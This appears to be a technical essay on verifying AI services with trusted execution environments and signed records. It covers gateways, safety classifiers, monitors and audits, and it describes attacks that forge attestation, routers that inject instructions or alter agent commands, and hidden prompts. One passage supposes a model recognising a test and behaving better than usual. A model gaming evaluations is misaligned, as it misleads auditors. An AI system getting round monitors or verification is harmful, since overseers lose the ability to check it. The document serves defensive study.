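Excluding the one-time hashing of the weights, checking and recording added 18 to 53 ms to runs of 2.8 to 231 seconds, always less than 1%. For inference on the same kinds of processor, PAL\*M took 0.7 to 1.0 seconds to produce hardware evidence, while KNOX took about 4 ms. The papers don't explain the difference, but much of it may come from the online NVIDIA service that PAL\*M's prototype uses.

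A running tool can make system calls without going back to the checking program. In a further test of 100 cases, the checking program stopped all the forbidden calls that passed through it but only 48% of those that tools made directly. Adding Linux's restrictions on system calls stopped the rest. However, the hardware report does not show that the program switched these restrictions on. The researchers propose recording the applied restrictions in a TDX register but have not yet done so.

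A host can also destroy the evidence by stopping the virtual machine during a run, since KNOX keeps the unfinished record in memory. Users would notice if they got no answer, but a regulator that sees only completed runs might not, so it should number each test in advance and ask about any missing ones.

### AEX: signatures without a TEE

All these designs need the operator's cooperation. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for commercial AI services, observes that TEEs help customers against a provider only when the provider is willing to be verified. *AEX* requires less cooperation, since the provider only has to add a signed field to its normal responses.

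The field contains a hash of the request and a hash of the answer. Formatting can change in transit, so AEX first converts both to a standard form. The client chooses whether the hash should cover the whole request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. In the last case, it also records which of those fields were absent. If the client's list includes a field for tools and the request has none, a gateway that adds one will cause a mismatch. The client can also mark the signature as required, in which case a service that can't provide one must return an error.

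Some changes to a request are legitimate, such as a gateway adding P to every message. The gateway can sign a receipt that contains the request's hash before the change, its hash after the change, and a name for the rule it applied. Several receipts can form a chain from the user's request to the "effective request" that the provider ran. Similar receipts cover changes to the answer, such as a safety filter removing a passage. The user can see who changed the text and under which rule, but not what P contains.

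A provider can choose not to issue a receipt. It could also add a hidden prompt on its own servers, sign the visible request and the answer, and pass every check, so AEX explicitly does not claim to prove that hidden prompts were absent. The signature may still be useful after a leak or in a court case, because a provider that signed an effective request without the hidden prompt would have signed a false statement.

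In a test on one computer, with a simulator in place of a model, all 100 measured runs passed verification. Median verification times ranged from 0.5 ms for a simple answer to 1.5 ms for a streamed answer that a gateway had rewritten. The test shows that the protocol takes little time to run, but not that different companies' systems would work together.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) describes a narrower signature for agents. It covers the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, and ties them to the request, the session and the turn. The agent's software does not act if any of these differ from what was signed. Harmless reformatting caused no false alarms in the tests. The signature leaves out ordinary text, so it would not protect a chatbot's answer.

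AEX can also run inside a TEE. Its format would then specify which request and answer belong together, and the attestation would identify the program that signed them.

### Several machines

So far, everything in the example runs in one TEE. In practice, the gateway, the main model, C and M may each run on a separate machine, and a request may pass through another company's router first.

Routers give customers access to many AI providers through one address. They decrypt the traffic, so a malicious router can add instructions to a request or change a command in the answer before an agent runs it. Xie and colleagues tried four attacks on an ordinary router: changing a command, replacing a software package with a similarly named one, making changes only under chosen conditions, and searching the traffic for passwords. All four worked on that router, but their own router, AEGIS, blocked them.

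The part of AEGIS that handles decrypted text is only 851 lines long and runs in a Nitro enclave. It forwards the text of requests and answers byte for byte. The permitted destinations are in the measured image, so the operator can pick one by name but can't supply an address. The whole route added 5.7 ms to a small request, including 2.0 ms from the enclave. A 1 MB request took an extra 52 ms.

AEGIS protects the text during an attested connection but doesn't issue records. This helps agents, which may act on the first lines of an answer before a signature over the whole answer could arrive. Xie and colleagues say operators who want evidence for later could add signed receipts with client nonces.

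The protection ends at the provider. AEGIS checks the provider's web certificate, which doesn't identify the software the provider runs, so the provider can still add a hidden prompt. If the next machine has a TEE, a router could require an approved measurement before forwarding anything, but the prototype does not do this. Bicakci also leaves linking evidence across several stages to future work.

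For the example service, the links could work like this. The gateway's measured code contains the approved measurements of the other three machines. It checks each machine's attestation report before sending it any text, and each machine returns a signed statement:

```
main model:  Sign( "model",   request, H(input), H(weights), H(answer) )
filter:      Sign( "filter",  request, H(answer), H(C), 0.12 )
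monitor:     Sign( "monitor", request, H(conversation), H(M), no alarm )
gateway:     Sign( "record",  request record, hashes of the statements above )
```

Here `request` is the hash of the nonce and message, so a machine can't reuse a statement from an earlier request. The gateway also checks that the answer's hash is the same in the first two statements and in its own record. If C had scored a harmless draft instead of the real answer, the hashes would differ. A similar statement would cover C's score for the message. The word at the start of each statement prevents one kind of statement from being accepted as another. Both KNOX and AEX use this method.

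The user's device could verify all four attestation reports, or verify only the gateway's and rely on the gateway's code to have checked the others. The second option is faster and lets the operator replace a machine without updating every app. But an error in the gateway's checks would affect every user, so the record should identify the other reports and the operator should keep them for auditors.

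The evidence in PAL\*M also includes a report from the graphics processor, which sets up an encrypted session with the virtual machine at start-up.

If M reads conversations hours later, the first record can contain only M's hash and a deadline. M's machine could then sign a second statement that includes the hash of the first record. A user who hasn't received the second statement by the deadline has evidence that the operator broke its promise.

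### Code with no other way to answer

A request record proves that P, the threshold of 0.80, C and M applied to a message under these conditions:

- The signing key never leaves the TEE, and a valid attestation report covers both the key and the program.
- The program hashes the values it uses and records any settings it reloads.
- The program can send an answer, or sign a record for one, only after it has used P, obtained the scores, compared them with the threshold and received M's verdict.
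- Every other machine involved has passed the same kind of check, and the record identifies it.
- The client rejects any answer that lacks a valid record with its own nonce.

The third condition is usually the hardest to check, because a reviewer must find every place where the program can send data or use the signing key. A maintenance function that returns the model's raw output would break the condition, and so would an error handler that releases the answer when C fails to respond.

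Some designs restrict the possible routes from the start. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, put a model and an output monitor in one TEE. The monitor has suspicious passages reworded, and only the cleaned text leaves the TEE. A record for such a system would have to hash the cleaned text, because that is what the user receives. The service in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) returns each result only over the connection that carried the request. The model's owner has a separate management connection, which receives no results. Once the model is ready, the service rejects any upload that would overwrite it.

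The amount of code also matters. Xie and colleagues planted ten faults in a minimal version of their relay and asked two AI coding tools to find them. One tool found eight and the other found all ten, though this was a small test with known faults. A full model server is far larger than 851 lines. The operator could therefore put the program that applies the threshold and signs the records in its own small TEE, and send all of the model server's output to the user through that program. Reviewers would still have to check that the model server uses the input it receives without adding to it, but they could look for ways around the filter in a much shorter program.

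## From a known configuration to known behaviour

A request record can show a user that the system prompt P, the classifier C with its threshold of 0.80 and the monitor M all applied to their message. But correct hashes don't guarantee that the chatbot follows its announced instructions or that the filter stops dangerous answers, which is what people want from prompts and filters.

### An objection from 2004

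Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004) pointed out in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that a remote party wants assurance that a program follows a security policy, while attestation only identifies the program. To conclude from the program's identity that it follows the policy, the remote party has to trust whoever wrote the software.

They proposed a trusted virtual machine like the one that runs Java programs. This kind runs a single program in a portable format, whereas TDX protects a whole operating system. The remote party sends checking code to the virtual machine, which runs the checks on the program and signs the results. In their prototype, the program belonged to a file-sharing network whose members could lie about which files they had. The checking code read each outgoing message and confirmed that any file it offered existed. Sending 5,000 messages took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds, with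 or without the checks.

The method still needs a hash to identify the virtual machine. It also works only for properties that someone can write as a program. A program can easily check that a file exists, but it can't easily check that an answer is harmless, which is why AI services use classifiers. C is in effect the kind of behavioural check that Haldar and colleagues wanted, although it makes mistakes.

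Sadeghi and Stüble, in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, gave the evaluation to a trusted third party. Call it T. It examines a configuration *S* and, if satisfied, signs

`Sign_T( S, property )`

Bechtold's *Property-based Remote Attestation* (2005) described this as translating properties into configurations and back. Sadeghi and Stüble mainly wanted to stop companies from using attestation to shut out rival operating systems, so they also designed ways to prove the property without revealing *S*. That would suit an operator with a secret threshold. An auditor could certify that the filter blocks everything scoring 0.85 or above without revealing to users that the exact threshold is 0.80.

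The certificate is only as reliable as the evaluation behind it. Sadeghi and Stüble conceded that working out a configuration's properties is difficult, if not impossible, in practice, and that T may have to revoke certificates when someone finds a bug. T can certify the threshold just by comparing two numbers, but it would be much harder to certify that P produces balanced answers.

*Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that records more about what happened during a run. It tracks an operation's memory writes and the order in which its instructions run, and ties the result to hashes of the inputs and outputs. A verifier can then tell whether the operation ran as written, without interference. This would catch an attack on the filter program, but it would not show whether the filter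 works well.

### Two programs, one photograph

Husain and Nguyen's simulation of hidden data retention, mentioned earlier, shows how far a program's behaviour can differ from what its identity suggests. It concerns Apple Reference Image, a system for proving that a photograph came from a real iPhone camera. Apple's Private Cloud Compute turns the raw sensor data into a viewable picture, so an approved program there needs access to the unencrypted pixels.

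Husain and Nguyen wrote two server programs that resize a photograph and return it. One keeps nothing, while the other also performs one step of training on a 64 × 64 version of the photograph and saves part of the gradient, the set of numbers used to adjust a model during training. The researchers put the hashes of both programs in a simulated transparency log. For all 27 test photographs, both programs passed the client's checks and returned identical files.

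The saved numbers contained the small picture. If *x* is the input, and ∇W and ∇b are the gradients for one neuron's weights and its bias (a constant the neuron adds), then in the simple network they used

`∇W = ∇b · x, and therefore x = ∇W / ∇b`

One division per value recovers the input, as long as ∇b isn't zero. The largest error in any pixel was 0.00000006. The saved data was about 48 KB, which is the size of 64 × 64 pixels with three colours and four bytes per value. It was not enough to recover the full-size photograph, but a larger gradient would have been.

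The experiment showed that a client can't detect hidden retention if it checks only that a release is in the log, even if it also compares outputs. Response times were little help, since the second program was at most 2.1 ms slower in the main test. The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the researchers approved both programs themselves. The two hashes were different, and the client rejected the second program once the researchers removed it from the log. Anyone who read that program's code could also have found the extra training step.

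The experiment did not test Apple's production system or its research environment. It used an ordinary software key in place of the secure hardware, and it is not evidence that Apple keeps or trains on these photographs.

The example service could have the same problem. Its operator might register two versions of the filter program, one of which exempts a few large customers. Both would block an ordinary tester's message at 0.88, so the tester would see no difference.

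Husain and Nguyen recommend giving the photograph program only temporary memory, and cutting off storage and outgoing connections unless it needs them and someone has audited them. This makes the program easier to review, because confirming that it has nowhere to save data takes less work than understanding everything it computes. These restrictions prevent leaks, but they don't make a model follow its prompt.

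### Disobeyed prompts and missed violations

A matching hash of P shows which instructions the model received. The model can still ignore them. In one of the tests that Schnabl and colleagues ran for *Attestable Audits*, the prompt told Llama-3.1-8B to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and nothing else. The model scored 51.4% overall and 57.4% when the researchers left out answers that their program could not read. If they counted unreadable answers as wrong, about one answer in ten was unreadable:

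`1 − 51.4 / 57.4 = 10.5%`

This was a small model with compressed weights, so the figure is weak evidence about larger ones. But the instruction was about as simple as a prompt can be, and a program could check whether the model had followed it. Checking whether a model has followed an instruction to give balanced financial advice takes human judgement or another model. Users who know a private prompt only by its hash, as on WhatsApp, can't even tell what behaviour would count as obeying it.

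The filter has a similar weakness. In the Proof-of-Guardrail tests, Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe messages. C could miss most violations at a threshold of 0.80, and every request record would still be valid. If C wrongly scored a dangerous message at 0.31, the system would answer it, and the record would correctly list the score, the threshold and the decision.

The effect of a threshold depends on the classifier that produces the scores. One classifier might give most dangerous messages more than 0.90, while another rarely goes above 0.60, so a threshold of 0.80 would catch most dangerous messages with the first and very few with the second. A user can identify which classifier ran by checking the hash of C, but someone has to test the classifier to learn how well it works.

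### Signing a test result

Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to attest such a test. Their aim is to let users verify that the model answering them is one that an auditor has tested, even if the company keeps the model secret and the auditor keeps the test questions secret. It works like this:

1. If the model is too large for the audit machine, a TEE compresses it and signs the hashes of both versions.
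2. The company and the auditor check the attestation of a fresh TEE. The company sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, an isolated area where neither the model nor the test code can interfere with the measurements. It then signs the hashes of the model and the test, and publishes the result in a transparency log.
4. A TEE that serves users downloads this evidence. It refuses to load any model whose hash doesn't match.
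5. For each question, it signs a statement that contains the hash of the model, the question, the answer and the test result.

A company that never sees the questions can't train its model on them. Jin and colleagues group the design with other "property cards", which are signed statements about a model's accuracy or fairness.

Step 3 needs care. Schnabl and colleagues explain that the attestation binds the model and the test to the result, but in their pseudocode the TEE attests only the two hashes and publishes the result separately. A literal implementation would leave the score unsigned, so a dishonest company could attach a better one. The signed data should therefore include the score.

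They tested Llama-3.1-8B on the multiple-choice questions, on summarising news articles, and on answering messages from a collection that includes attempts to provoke toxic replies, with 500 prompts for each test. A separate classifier judged 2.4% of its replies to these messages toxic, compared with 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. The summaries were worse, with a similarity to the reference summaries of 0.47 instead of 0.58.

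With the enclave, the overhead is 48 times GPU inference, as mentioned earlier. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction matches ordinary processors without an enclave. The team expects GPUs that support attestation to reduce the overhead to as little as five times.

A signed score may still not reflect how a system behaves in use. A toxicity rate of 2.4% means 12 replies out of 500, so with sampling error the true rate on messages of this kind could be anywhere from about 1.4% to 4.1%. Users may also send quite different messages. A model that recognised the test and behaved better than usual would get a genuine signature on a misleading result. And if a company audits a compressed model but deploys the original, the signed hashes from step 1 show that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

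### Changing the prompt after the audit

The audit identifies the model by its hash, but not the rest of the service. The toxicity test's code included a system prompt, a short instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the result describes the model under that prompt, with no filter. If the example service runs the same model with P, C and M, the score may be too high or too low for that service.

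A signed test result that omits the configuration can mislead users once the operator changes it. Suppose the auditor tests the complete service with P and a threshold of 0.80, but the signed result identifies only the model and the test. A week later the operator raises the threshold to 0.95. The model's hash is the same, so every check still passes, and users see a good score that was measured at the old threshold.

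The remedy is for the audit to name everything that affected the result:

`config = H( program, main model, P, C, 0.80, M )`

`audit  = Sign( config, H(test), result )`

Each request record would then contain the same `config` value:

| Change after the audit | Does an audit of the model alone still match? | Does an audit of `config` still match? |
|---|---|---|
| New weights for the main model | No | No |
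| New system prompt | Yes | No |
| Threshold raised to 0.95 | Yes | No |
| Different classifier or monitor | Yes | No |

A mismatch means that nobody has tested this version and the operator needs a new audit, though the service may be no worse. If a test produced 500 answers of 200 tokens each, the prototype would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80, while an ordinary GPU would take about eight minutes. An operator could afford to run such a test every week. An audit that needs human judges would be harder to repeat that often.

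Threshold changes don't always require a new run. The audit could save C's scores for the test messages and publish how many violations the filter would catch at each setting, perhaps 140 out of 200 at 0.80 and 65 at 0.95. When the operator changed the threshold, users could look up the new figure. This doesn't work for a new prompt, because the model would write different answers and C would have to score them again. It also fails for long conversations, where blocking one message changes what the user writes next.

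If the threshold is secret, the auditor could use Sadeghi and Stüble's approach and certify that the current configuration catches at least 60% of the test violations. Users would learn what they most want to know about the filter without learning how to keep violations just below its threshold.

### The operator's own machines

All of this evidence depends on keys inside processors, and the company that users want to check often controls the machines. Cloud customers can use a TEE to protect their data from the company that hosts it. But when an AI company runs its service in its own data centre, it is also the host. It employs the guards and technicians, and it can open the servers.

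In 2025, researchers with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment extracted signing keys from Intel's attestation system. They then forged attestation reports that passed standard verification, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs. In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues published *DDRop*, which describes another attack that requires a brief visit to install a small device with $159 of parts. On Intel TDX, they made a rogue virtual machine report the launch measurement of a legitimate one. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

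An operator that did this could run the example service with no filter and still present a valid report for the published image. It would also control the key that signs the request records, so every record would pass. Hashing more of the configuration would not help, because the operator could forge those hashes too. The attacks show that this is possible but are not evidence that any AI company has done it.

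The chip makers do not promise that their products will prevent such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a response to one of the key-extraction attacks, repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. For related attacks, Intel suggested a stronger memory protection mode, but De Meulemeester and colleagues found that an attacker could still forge the launch measurement of their own virtual machine in that mode. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a notice about an earlier physical attack, said the company planned no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists firmware updates for a physical attack that the company also considered out of scope.

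This position is reasonable for a cloud customer whose main worry is remote attackers, but it leaves a large security gap for a user who relies on attestation to check the company that owns the server.

Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a flaw that let a malicious host forge attestation reports using only software, without physical access. AMD treated this flaw as a vulnerability and listed firmware updates. Clients that refuse outdated firmware, as WhatsApp's does, can avoid unpatched machines.

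The most practical safeguard against physical attacks at present is to run the service in someone else's data centre. The developer in Proof-of-Guardrail rents a machine from AWS and would need help from someone inside Amazon to tamper with it physically. Users have to trust the cloud company, which has less reason to cheat on the developer's behalf, though a government could compel it to cooperate.

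Users also need to know that the machine is in that data centre, and a standard attestation report may not show this. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing, and that WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems. Intel has designed an endorsement that lets a data centre's operator sign for particular processors, but its tools were not yet available when the Ritual employee wrote. Such a signature would help most if it came from an independent cloud company, because if an AI company signs for its own machines, users have only its word that nobody has tampered with them.

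Better hardware may eventually help. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes a protective layer that detects physical attacks. But AMD is adding it to specialised chips, not server processors, and doesn't expect samples until the second half of 2027.

Another option is to use several operators or several kinds of TEE, so that an attacker has to compromise all of them. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on more than one maker's hardware and letting each party decide which attestation to trust. The example service could have two independent companies run C on every message. Since C normally gives the same message the same score, a large difference would show that at least one company was not running it properly. This would weaken privacy, because both companies' machines would have to read the message and a break-in at either could expose it.
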